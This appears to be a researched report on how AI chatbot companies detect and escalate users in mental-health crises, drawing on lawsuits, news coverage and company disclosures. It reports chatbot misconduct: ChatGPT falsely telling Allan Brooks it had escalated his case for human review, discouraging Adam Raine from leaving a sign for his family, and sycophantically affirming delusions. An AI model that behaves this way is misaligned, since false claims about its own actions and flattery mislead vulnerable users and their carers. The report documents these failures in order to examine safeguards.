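*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, reported that OpenAI had used outsourced workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic. The workers, employed by a contractor called Sama, read and labelled disturbing text so that a model could learn to recognise similar text.

Like human reviewers, labellers read disturbing text and decide how to classify it, but they typically receive a passage without information about who wrote it. The categories they choose train a model that will score other people's messages months later. If the author was in danger, the labeller has no account to look up and no colleague to alert, and the danger may have passed years ago.

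Someone who handles live cases needs the rest of the conversation and the authority to contact somebody, and has perhaps an hour to act. Mistakes are also more serious, because a reviewer who misjudges one case in a thousand may leave a person without help, whereas the same error rate in labelling barely changes the model. A company can therefore pay for a great deal of labelling and still be unable to escalate crises.

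### Sophie Rottenberg's 1,800 pages

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. Her parents knew that she was anxious and slept badly, and she first used the word "depression" around Thanksgiving. Neither they nor her best friend knew how serious it was. Her mother, Laura Reiley, said in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that Rottenberg's therapist had no idea she was suicidal.

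Rottenberg had been confiding in a ChatGPT therapist persona named Harry. Months after her death, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found the conversation, which ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Reiley gave it to NPR, so its contents are documented. Reiley's belief that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people is harder to test, because the transcript can't show what Rottenberg would have done without it.

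ChatGPT did recommend 988 to Rottenberg, but it is unclear whether she contacted the line. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a connection to someone trained in assessing suicide risk, and that chatbots do not provide one. The connection Wilcox describes is closer to a warm handoff than to the referral ChatGPT gave.

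The people who could have driven to her home or changed her treatment did not have the information, which was stored on OpenAI's servers. If the Times account is right, nobody at the company was looking for such conversations.

A reviewer might not have saved her. She hid her suicidal thoughts from a therapist, and she may have told ChatGPT about them because she thought no person would read the conversation. If OpenAI had announced that staff read conversations about suicide, she might have hidden them from ChatGPT too. Still, a reviewer would have had months of her messages to read, whereas an average call to 988 lasts 14 minutes.

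Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue, so no lawsuit from them has forced OpenAI to disclose whether its classifiers flagged any of her messages. The plaintiffs in the next case gave figures for the flags.

### The flags in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Their complaint quotes his chats at length, but its claims about OpenAI's systems and motives remain allegations.

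The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* shows that the family's original complaint already contained the totals.

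If the figures are right, the threshold is hard to blame, because even a strict cut-off of 90% would have sent Adam's account to a reviewer about once a week. A weekly count per account would also have shown the roughly eightfold rise, without a sophisticated model. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI could already analyse whole conversations for such patterns.

According to the complaint, the classifiers also made a serious error, scoring the last photograph Adam uploaded, on the day he died, at 0% for self-harm. ChatGPT's reply, as quoted in the complaint, shows that the chatbot had interpreted the picture correctly. The most likely explanation is that the image classifier scored the picture alone, while the chatbot also had the conversation around it. According to OpenAI documentation cited in the complaint, the moderation tool is up to 99.8% accurate on self-harm content,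 but accuracy is as poor a measure here as it was for Crisis Text Line.

ChatGPT also had information about Adam's earlier suicide attempts, which most AI systems lack about their users. According to the complaint, Adam told it about several in March and April 2025 and said that nobody else knew. He also wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to. This exchange is relevant to the argument that bringing in outside help violates a user's privacy, because Adam wanted his family to find out then.

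The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation despite the flags. It contrasts this with how ChatGPT handles copyright: it refuses to reproduce the text of a recent book, and it refused when Adam asked for a picture of a celebrity. The comparison is effective, but ending the chat would have been a poor remedy by itself. The complaint's account of the flags also mentions no employee who read one, which is a more telling gap.

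The Times reconstruction supports the explanation that software scored messages to decide what to block, and that nobody at OpenAI collected the scores to find people in danger. The plaintiffs write that OpenAI "tracked" Adam's crisis in real time, which suggests that somebody was watching. If the first explanation is right, OpenAI was less callous than the complaint implies, but Adam was no safer.

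### Changes to the chatbot's own rules

The complaint also alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI dropped its rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm, and told it to give users "a space" to feel heard and not to change the subject or leave the conversation. In February 2025, according to the complaint, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instead asked the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

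The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI did this to keep users engaged. There is also an innocent explanation, since many clinicians would rather keep a suicidal person talking than meet them with a refusal. But a crisis line keeps people talking so that a counsellor can assess them and get them help, whereas OpenAI's new instructions, as quoted in the complaint, kept users talking to software that could not bring in anyone else.

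The chatbot's replies were thus the main safeguard, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that they became less reliable as conversations grew longer. The complaint cites test results that the company published that month. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of dialogue. Adam was eventually exchanging more than 650 messages a day with the model.

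### OpenAI's answer in court

OpenAI filed its defence in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy and said that the full chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The complaint gives some support to the second point, quoting Adam as saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

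Both points may help OpenAI on what caused Adam's death, but they help less on whether it should have escalated his case. If ChatGPT directed him to get help more than 100 times, it detected a reason for concern each time, and the next step always depended on a 16-year-old who was hiding his condition from his parents. A long history of suicidal thoughts is also a reason to prioritise a case.

The legal question was still open in late 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on families pursuing their cases in a San Francisco court.

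### Allan Brooks and the report that went nowhere

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, tried to escalate his own case. He spent some 300 hours talking with ChatGPT in 2025, and it persuaded him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs* that Brooks neglected food and sleep and sent warnings to officials. Google's chatbot Gemini eventually helped him see that none of it was true.

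OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy would have been of little use in Brooks's case. He was not writing about self-harm or violence, and none of the five categories that Markov and colleagues named covered a user who was losing touch with reality.

Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) gives the best account of what happened when Brooks tried to alert OpenAI through ChatGPT. Steven Adler worked at OpenAI for four years, co-wrote the 2022 moderation paper, and read more than a million words of the transcript with Brooks's permission. Once Brooks understood what had happened to him, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about it. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" so that OpenAI could look at it. Brooks doubted this and asked for proof. ChatGPT answered that his expressions of distress had automatically set off a critical flag and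 that it had triggered another one manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it told him the case was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

ChatGPT could do none of this. It cannot start a human review or see whether a classifier has flagged a conversation, as Landymore also reported in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. ChatGPT's claims were so convincing that Adler, who knew the systems, asked OpenAI whether it had added such a feature. The company confirmed that it had not, according to Nolan (2025) in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

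Such a false promise may be worse than silence, because someone who believes help is coming has a reason to stop looking for it. Adler mentions another user who thought ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and died in a confrontation with police in April 2025. His details match those of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, whose case Nolan describes from reporting in Rolling Stone. On the day he died, Taylor told ChatGPT that he meant to "spill blood" and to provoke officers into shooting him. The chatbot at first appeared to encourage him and later urged him to get help. His father called the police that day, hoping for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor charged at the officers with a knife, and they killed him. Neither account suggests that anyone had warned the father or the officers about what Taylor had told the chatbot.

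Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support desk, in emails that Adler quotes. He said he wanted to "formally report a deeply troubling experience", described its severe psychological impact on him, warned that others might be less lucky, and offered the full transcripts. After an exchange with an automated screener, he received a personal reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and how to manage what it remembered about him.

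He replied that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for immediate escalation to the trust and safety or legal team. The next message said that chatbots sometimes make things up and suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down.

Brooks's report was very clear. He was lucid, had evidence, and named the department that should have had his case. A mother writing in panic about her son would probably get no better response from the same support staff. It is unclear from the emails whether the staff had nowhere to send such a case, which would call for a new procedure, or failed to recognise one, which would call for better training.

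### What Adler's classifiers found

Adler then asked whether OpenAI could have spotted the problem without Brooks's help. He scored ChatGPT's side of the conversation with classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab and released to the public. The classifiers grew out of the research described in the two organizations' paper *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

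These results show that a tool OpenAI already had gave a strong signal in a case known to be bad, but not how many harmless conversations would give the same signal. A chatbot that tends to flatter people will also agree steadily with someone planning a wedding, and if half of all long chats scored 85%, reviewers would get more false alarms than they could handle. Adler would have needed a sample of ordinary conversations to estimate precision. His narrower complaint to Nolan, that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", still stands, and OpenAI had not said publicly that it used the classifiers on live conversations.

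Based on the case, Adler recommends that companies stop their chatbots from misdescribing their own abilities and use the safety tools they have. He also recommends nudging users in very long sessions to start new ones, because safeguards weaken as a conversation grows. Finally, he wants support teams properly staffed, which according to Wilkins means with people trained in this kind of distress. Only this last measure would put a trained person in touch with the user. The first would cost the least, and it would have sent Brooks to the support desk a few hours sooner.

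OpenAI's spokesperson replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress, with referrals to professional help and reminders to take breaks. The spokesperson did not mention the support desk.

### The emails that reached Sam Altman

In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that the emails put this new kind of chatbot behaviour "on our radar".

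Kwon's wording suggests that the company treated the emails as evidence about its product. That was sensible, but any of the senders might have been unwell, and the Times does not report that anyone checked on them.

OpenAI employees had seen something similar in 2020, when an app called Replika used the company's technology to provide artificial companions. Some users wrote on forums that they depended on these companions to cope with depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model handled questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued about whether to let adults decide for themselves, and OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

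OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2024, when its researchers and a team from MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have used it more. Either way, heavy use is a clue to which accounts to look at first.

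OpenAI's most urgent response in the spring of 2025 concerned flattery. On 25 April it released an update that its testers had found too eager to please, and decided to withdraw it after two days of public ridicule. Altman also considered the March version that replaced it too sycophantic. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at the time, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

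OpenAI was also doing slower work on vulnerable users. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, presented this work to colleagues in June. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose lab compared the two models, found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems. She said it still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation, but OpenAI told the Times that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

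The Times found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters collected these cases from outside the company, so the number is a minimum and can't be used to calculate a rate. OpenAI could not have supplied a better figure for most of the period because it had not been looking for such cases. By November 2025, it was searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm, which produces cases that someone has to read, and had begun to alert some parents.

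## August to December 2025: OpenAI describes its review process and counts users at risk

On 26 August 2025, the week Adam Raine's parents sued it, OpenAI explained how it handled ChatGPT users who seemed at risk of harming themselves or others. Human reviewers read the conversations of users who planned to hurt others and could refer cases to the police. ChatGPT gave suicidal users a sympathetic reply and a crisis-line number. In October the company estimated that more than a million users showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week. It also estimated how many showed signs of psychosis or dependence on ChatGPT.

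### Two tracks

A small team trained on OpenAI's usage policies reviewed threats to others. The team could ban accounts, but the company reserved police referrals for cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI revised this process in 2026, after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

OpenAI described an automated process for self-harm, with no employee involved at any point. Since early 2023 the company had trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and to reply with empathy. Classifiers checked the replies and blocked any that broke the rules, with stricter limits for minors and for people who had not logged in. ChatGPT was also trained to refer suicidal users to the crisis lines 988 in the United States and Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and to a directory of helplines elsewhere. Users saw a referral only if the model detected the danger and responded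 as intended.

OpenAI said it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. That is a good reason not to send police to Daniel's home, but a weaker one for having no trained person read his conversation. OpenAI's staff already read the conversations of users who threatened others, and one reader inside the company would expose Daniel far less than a police visit.

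OpenAI's policy was already shifting in September. According to Fortune (2025), Sam Altman told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI might call the authorities if a minor talked seriously about suicide and the company could not reach the parents. Days later, in a statement on privacy, OpenAI argued that conversations with AI deserve something like legal privilege, with exceptions that might go to human review. One exception was "threats to someone's life". The statement listed plans to harm others separately, so "someone" may have included the user. OpenAI also introduced alerts to parents that month.

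### Too much intervention or too little

The announcement angered many people, who had not expected OpenAI's employees to read their chats, let alone report them. Al-Sibai collected their objections in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Some pointed out that armed officers often make a mental health crisis worse. Others expected the monitoring to expand beyond violence to whatever else governments asked for. A public defender worried about lawyers, who often write about crimes for work.

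Al-Sibai also asked how OpenAI would stop "swatting", in which someone impersonates an enemy and makes threats so that police raid the enemy's home. A reviewer who sees only an account and its messages might well be fooled. In *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, the German news site heise online reports that it asked OpenAI whether it scanned every chat, including those of paying customers who had kept their data out of training, and had received no answer by publication. The article also raises the question of whether OpenAI would call the police where the user lived or where the company had its offices.

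Other critics thought OpenAI did too little. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* noted that a human therapist would have had to report that Sophie Rottenberg was a danger to herself, but ChatGPT reported nothing. Axios also mentioned a 56-year-old man who had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. OpenAI's process for violence would have covered him only if he had revealed a plan to hurt someone. Bereaved parents testified in Congress in September, according to O'Brien's (2025) *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to 'suicide coach'*. By early November, OpenAI faced seven more lawsuits over suicides and delusions, according to Fortune (2025).

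Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the free speech group FIRE, had little sympathy for the outrage. He wrote that people had blamed OpenAI for what unwell users did and had now got the guardrails they wanted. The software developer Manton Reece was pleased to learn that human review existed and wondered whether OpenAI would eventually need "a team of real therapists on call" (Reece, 2025).

The two complaints conflict less than they seem to. Most of the anger was about police and surveillance, while the families wanted someone to step in before a death. A trained counsellor or a relative could do that without a police visit. OpenAI was considering similar approaches: one-click access to emergency services, a network of licensed therapists users could reach through ChatGPT, and an option for adults to let the company contact someone they had chosen.

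### The weaknesses OpenAI admitted

OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes produced content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. The company said it was adjusting its thresholds. Lowering a cut-off from 50% to 40%, for example, would catch a dangerous message that scores 45%. According to the complaint filed by Adam Raine's parents, the classifier scored his last photograph at 0%, so a lower cut-off would not have caught it.

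The other weakness OpenAI described was that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that broke the company's rules. A plausible reason is that the model bases each reply on everything written so far, so hundreds of intimate, agreeable messages can outweigh what it learned in training.

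This is a serious flaw in a process that relies on the chatbot's replies, because people in trouble may talk to it for a very long time, as Raine, Rottenberg and Allan Brooks did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after an early study of heavy users, OpenAI's safety researchers had suggested reminders to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI set the idea aside for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had fared.

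OpenAI also admitted that it had concentrated on acute self-harm and neglected other kinds of distress. It gave the example of a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and says he can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this as play and encourage him by asking curious questions.

### What OpenAI changed

In September OpenAI began routing conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and, according to the company, apply safety rules more consistently. By October it was also sending some of these conversations to an updated version of GPT-5 Instant, a faster model. Rerouting gives the user a more careful reply but does not send the conversation to a person.

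OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on the updated model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of the company's guidelines 65% less often than in August. OpenAI also tested the model on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each category, using software to grade the replies. The version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had launched in August as an improvement gave acceptable replies 77% of the time on suicide and self-harm, and 27% of the time on psychosis, mania and similar conditions. The updated model scored 91% and 92%.

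Clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, depending on the category. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits the precision of these scores. OpenAI made tests on mental health and emotional reliance a standard step before releasing a model, as it confirmed for GPT-5.1 in November. Willison (2025), a blog by the software developer Simon Willison, criticises the "vanishingly little detail" about what the company's benchmarks cover.

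OpenAI built a test for long conversations from realistic scenarios in which its models were likely to fail, and in October it reported over 95% reliability. But long conversations remained a problem. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported in May that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% on another set of hard cases. If this means the share of safe replies rose by half, the earlier share was at most two-thirds.

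The May update also addressed cases where users reveal a danger in one chat and ask a related question in another. A separate model now writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time when a serious risk arises. In OpenAI's tests, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI described them only as a way to improve ChatGPT's replies, but they could also save reviewers from reading weeks of messages. Reviewers would still have to check them against the conversations, given the lower score for accuracy.

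### How many users show signs of crisis

To estimate how many users were at risk, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing the conversations in each category and had outside clinicians check its definitions. It then searched real ChatGPT traffic for such conversations. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts the resulting percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

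| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users in a week | Number of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood. OpenAI counted emotional attachment as a concern when it seemed to come at the expense of a user's relationships, obligations or well-being.

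The share of messages is lower than the share of users in every row, presumably because people in distress also send messages about other things. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

The three groups add up to nearly 3 million people, but some users belong to more than one. If the estimates are right, the true total is between 1.2 million and 3 million a week. The total over a year would be higher, because some of the people in crisis in June were not in crisis in January.

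These figures do not show whether ChatGPT makes people suicidal. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is far above OpenAI's 0.15%, but it counts thoughts over a year, while OpenAI counted explicit planning or intent in users' messages over one week. Many suicidal people never tell anyone, and others may not discuss it with ChatGPT.

Most of the 1.2 million users were not about to die. Altman had said in his interview with Carlson that about 15,000 people worldwide take their own lives each week and that, if 10% of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 may have talked to it first. The World Health Organization's figure of 720,000 suicides a year works out to about 14,000 a week. Altman's rough estimate assumes that ChatGPT users die by suicide as often as everyone else, which nobody has established. But even if all 1,500 had written explicitly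 about their plans that week, they would make up only one in 800 of the users OpenAI counted. Attempts are much more common than deaths, so more than 1,500 people were in serious danger, but a reviewer would still have to find them among a far larger group.

### Why the count is uncertain

OpenAI called its estimates initial and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. The main difficulty is that the behaviour is rare, so small detection errors have a large effect on the total.

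If only 0.05% of users showed suicidal planning or intent, a detector that found all of them but wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would report 0.15%. If the true share were 0.3%, a detector that missed half of these users and wrongly flagged no one would also report 0.15%. At ChatGPT's size, the true number of such users would be 400,000 in the first case and 2.4 million in the second. OpenAI could narrow this range by having clinicians check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, but it did not publish an error range or the detector's sensitivity and precision.

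Outsiders have little to check the estimate against. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a study of how language models handle crises, found no standard way to classify mental health crises in open-ended chat and no clinically validated set of example conversations. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found only 73 queries about suicidal thoughts in the health benchmarks it examined, or 0.39% of the total, and just nine of them came from tests built around conversations with a chatbot.

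Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned that AI companies prefer to publish findings that make them look in control of mental health problems, according to Santa Clara University. OpenAI's post partly fits that description, since its subtitle advertises a 65% to 80% reduction in bad replies. But the company also volunteered a number that was bound to produce alarming headlines, and its competitors had published nothing comparable. Anthropic had reported in June 2025 that about 3% of conversations with Claude were emotional or therapeutic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), but that figure includes people who were in no danger.

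Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months to a year. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had grown to more than 900 million weekly users, but gave no new estimate of how many were in crisis. If the share had stayed at 0.15%, the suicidal group would have grown to about 1.35 million. Researchers were still using the old percentage in November 2026, including in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of how people with suicidal thoughts use chatbots.

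### Why most flags are false alarms

Counting users at risk is easier than deciding whom to help, because a company can correct a total for its detector's average error, while a reviewer needs to know whether a particular user is in danger. OpenAI illustrated the difficulty in a footnote with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

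An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A chatbot has 10 million users, and 1,000 of them, also one in 10,000, are at imminent risk of suicide. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 900 of the people in danger. Its false-alarm rate is 1%, so it also wrongly flags 99,990 of the 9,999,000 other users. Only 900 of the 100,890 flags are real, a precision of 0.9%. A reviewer would have to read about 112 flagged conversations to find one person at imminent risk.

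The general formula is

precision = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p)),

where p is the share of users at risk, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate. When p is tiny, false alarms dominate the result. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% would improve precision only from 0.9% to 1%, while halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double it.

The company could therefore add a stricter model that checks every flag before a person sees it. This model might read the whole conversation instead of the single message the classifier scored. Suppose the stricter model keeps 80% of the real cases and 2% of the false ones.

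| Invented example | People at imminent risk | Everyone else | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the stricter model | 720 | about 2,000 | 26% |

Reviewers now have about 2,700 conversations to read, and roughly one in four involves someone at imminent risk. But they never see the conversations of another 280 people in danger, because the classifier missed 100 of them and the stricter model discarded 180 that the classifier had flagged.

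The company could try to catch some of the missed cases by lowering the classifier's threshold. If that raised its sensitivity to 97% and its false-alarm rate to 3%, it would flag 776 people at risk and about 6,000 others. Reviewers would reach 56 more people at risk but read about 4,000 more false alarms, or about 71 for each additional person reached. Whether this is worthwhile depends on having enough reviewers, since the extra reading could delay help for the other 720.

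The stricter model also has to make different mistakes from the classifier. Both might wrongly flag a convincing suicide scene in a novel. If the stricter model let through 20% of the false flags instead of 2%, precision would fall from 26% to about 3.5%. Reading the rest of the conversation would help, because an earlier message might show that the user is writing a novel.

Swaminathan and colleagues' telehealth detector had a precision of 66%, but crises were much more common in the messages it screened, at roughly one in 200. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 4% if only one message in 10,000 involved a crisis.

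A false alarm in this example is a person who is not at imminent risk, but many of these people may still be suffering. If OpenAI's 0.15% figure applied to the invented chatbot, 15,000 of its users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Some of them would be among the 99,990 people falsely flagged, and a kind reply and a crisis-line number would be a reasonable response.

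How accurate a flag has to be therefore depends on what the company does with it. Showing a crisis-line number unnecessarily only briefly irritates most users. Sending police to everyone the stricter model flagged, without human review, would bring officers to about 2,000 people who were not at imminent risk and 720 who were. Human review can remove many of these errors before anyone calls the police. It is at least as necessary in OpenAI's process for violence, because users about to attack someone are probably even rarer than users about to attempt suicide.

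## Winter 2025 to autumn 2026: sending users to crisis lines

A company can refer a user to a crisis line without waiting for a human reviewer. By February 2026, most leading chatbot companies gave suicidal users some kind of helpline information. The companies differed in what triggered it, how easy it was to use and whether the chatbot continued the conversation.

### What each company shows

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published the most detail. In December 2025 the company described a classifier that scans active conversations on Claude.ai and displays a banner when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. The banner offers a chat with a trained person, a helpline to call, or a list of services in the user's country. In an undated protocol, Anthropic says the banner also appears when a user asks how to help somebody else in distress. Because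 fiction also triggers the banner, the classifier doesn't have to tell a novelist from a person in danger, which is the hardest part of detection, but many users see banners they don't need.

The classifier is separate from Claude, so the banner can appear even when Claude's reply misses the danger. Anthropic's help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says that users can dismiss the banner and that, once they have seen it, it does not return for about two hours. If Daniel saw the banner at eleven at night and felt much worse by midnight, only Claude's replies could refer him to a crisis line again before about one in the morning. But if the banner returned after every message, people would soon learn to ignore it.

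The help page also sends users to Koko, a nonprofit with a free online tool for making a safety plan. The plan is a short list of a person's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make their surroundings safer. Making one takes about five minutes, and users can do it while they wait for a helpline to answer. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan, so the tool adds something the banner lacks. But Anthropic advises users to make the plan when they feel steadier, and tells anyone in crisis to contact a helpline first.

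Google's approach changed during 2026. In February, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, Gemini's guidelines had the chatbot redirect users to crisis resources and end the conversation when a prompt was very likely about suicide or self-harm. In April, *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announced a "one-touch" panel that lets a user chat with, call or text a crisis hotline, or open its website. The panel's offer of help stays visible for the rest of the conversation, which implies that the conversation continues. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards* describes a version that links to the 988 website.

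Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, had no such feature for its first two years. Around October 2024 it added a pop-up that directed users to 988 if they typed phrases about suicide or self-harm, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The company announced the pop-up one day after the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, filed a lawsuit. Facebook and Crisis Text Line had stopped using phrase lists years earlier because they found them too inaccurate.

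Less information is public about the other companies. Meta's documents for its Llama models are written for outside developers, who can use a classifier called Llama Guard to block replies that encourage self-harm and can decide whether to show a banner. Meta knows more about crisis escalation than any of its rivals, through Facebook, but little of that experience appears in the Llama documents that Saltz and Leibowicz summarise. xAI, the maker of Grok, classes self-harm as a "critical harm" in its January 2025 usage policy, and Grok reportedly offers crisis resources inconsistently. The Chinese company DeepSeek's terms of use did not mention the subject.

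The table lists these practices by date. The February 2026 entries come from Saltz and Leibowicz, and a dash marks a detail that the published descriptions don't specify.

| Company and date | Trigger | What the user sees | Who supplies the services | Does the chat continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, October 2024 | Phrases about suicide or self-harm | Pop-up | 988 | – |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts or related fiction | Banner with chat, phone and local services | ThroughLine | Yes |
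| Google, February 2026 | Prompt very likely to concern suicide or self-harm | Crisis resources | – | No |
| Google, April 2026 | Gemini recognises a potential crisis | One-touch panel that stays visible | Crisis hotlines, including 988 | Yes |
| Meta (Llama), February 2026 | Llama Guard, if the developer uses it | Blocked reply or banner, if the developer chooses | The developer | The developer decides |
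| xAI, February 2026 | – | Crisis resources, reportedly inconsistent | – | – |
| DeepSeek, February 2026 | No published policy | – | – | – |

The replies varied in wording as well as in what triggered them. Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce one that lists four services and suggests talking to a friend, a doctor or a spiritual leader, and another that is a one-sentence refusal followed by a link.

### Who keeps the list of services

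A language model that writes a helpline number from memory can get it wrong. *Between Help and Harm*, the September 2025 study of crisis replies, found that chatbots commonly gave generic or American contact details even though the researchers were testing them outside the United States. Models can also give outdated or invented numbers, and someone who calls a dead line may not try again.

Anthropic avoids this by taking its list from ThroughLine, an organisation that verifies and maintains a directory of crisis services in more than 170 countries. The software picks services by the user's location, for example 988 in the United States and Canada, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and Life Link in Japan. ThroughLine's public site, Find A Helpline, also appears in the longer of the two replies described above.

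A directory can show that a crisis line exists and when it is open, but it can't guarantee that a counsellor will be available. ThroughLine helped write Anthropic's help page, which tells users that they may have to wait when demand is high and suggests staying on the line, switching from phone to chat or trying another service.

### How chatbots reply to users in crisis

The rest of the reply can undermine the banner shown to a suicidal user. *Between Help and Harm* examined five models' replies to single messages, using 2,046 messages drawn at random from 12 public datasets on mental health. Each model answered every message three times. Software then graded the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), following criteria written by a team that included psychologists and people with experience of mental illness.

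Between 0.26% and 2.79% of each model's replies were harmful. About 60% of the messages involved no crisis, which lowered these rates. When a message expressed suicidal thoughts, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano gave a harmful reply 0.35% of the time, DeepSeek's model 0.96% and xAI's grok-4-fast 6.4%. When a message involved self-injury without a wish to die, grok-4-fast gave a harmful reply 17.5% of the time. It often gave a brief caution and then the dangerous information. A company's published policy is a poor guide to how its chatbot behaves, since xAI had one and did badly, while DeepSeek did well without one.

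Indirect messages caused some of the worst failures. One user had written a farewell letter and asked for a checklist of what else to do "before I'm gone". gpt-4o-mini responded as if the user were resigning from a job, with advice on returning company property and updating LinkedIn. A model could misread Daniel's request for help with a letter to his sister in the same way if he left out the part about Sunday.

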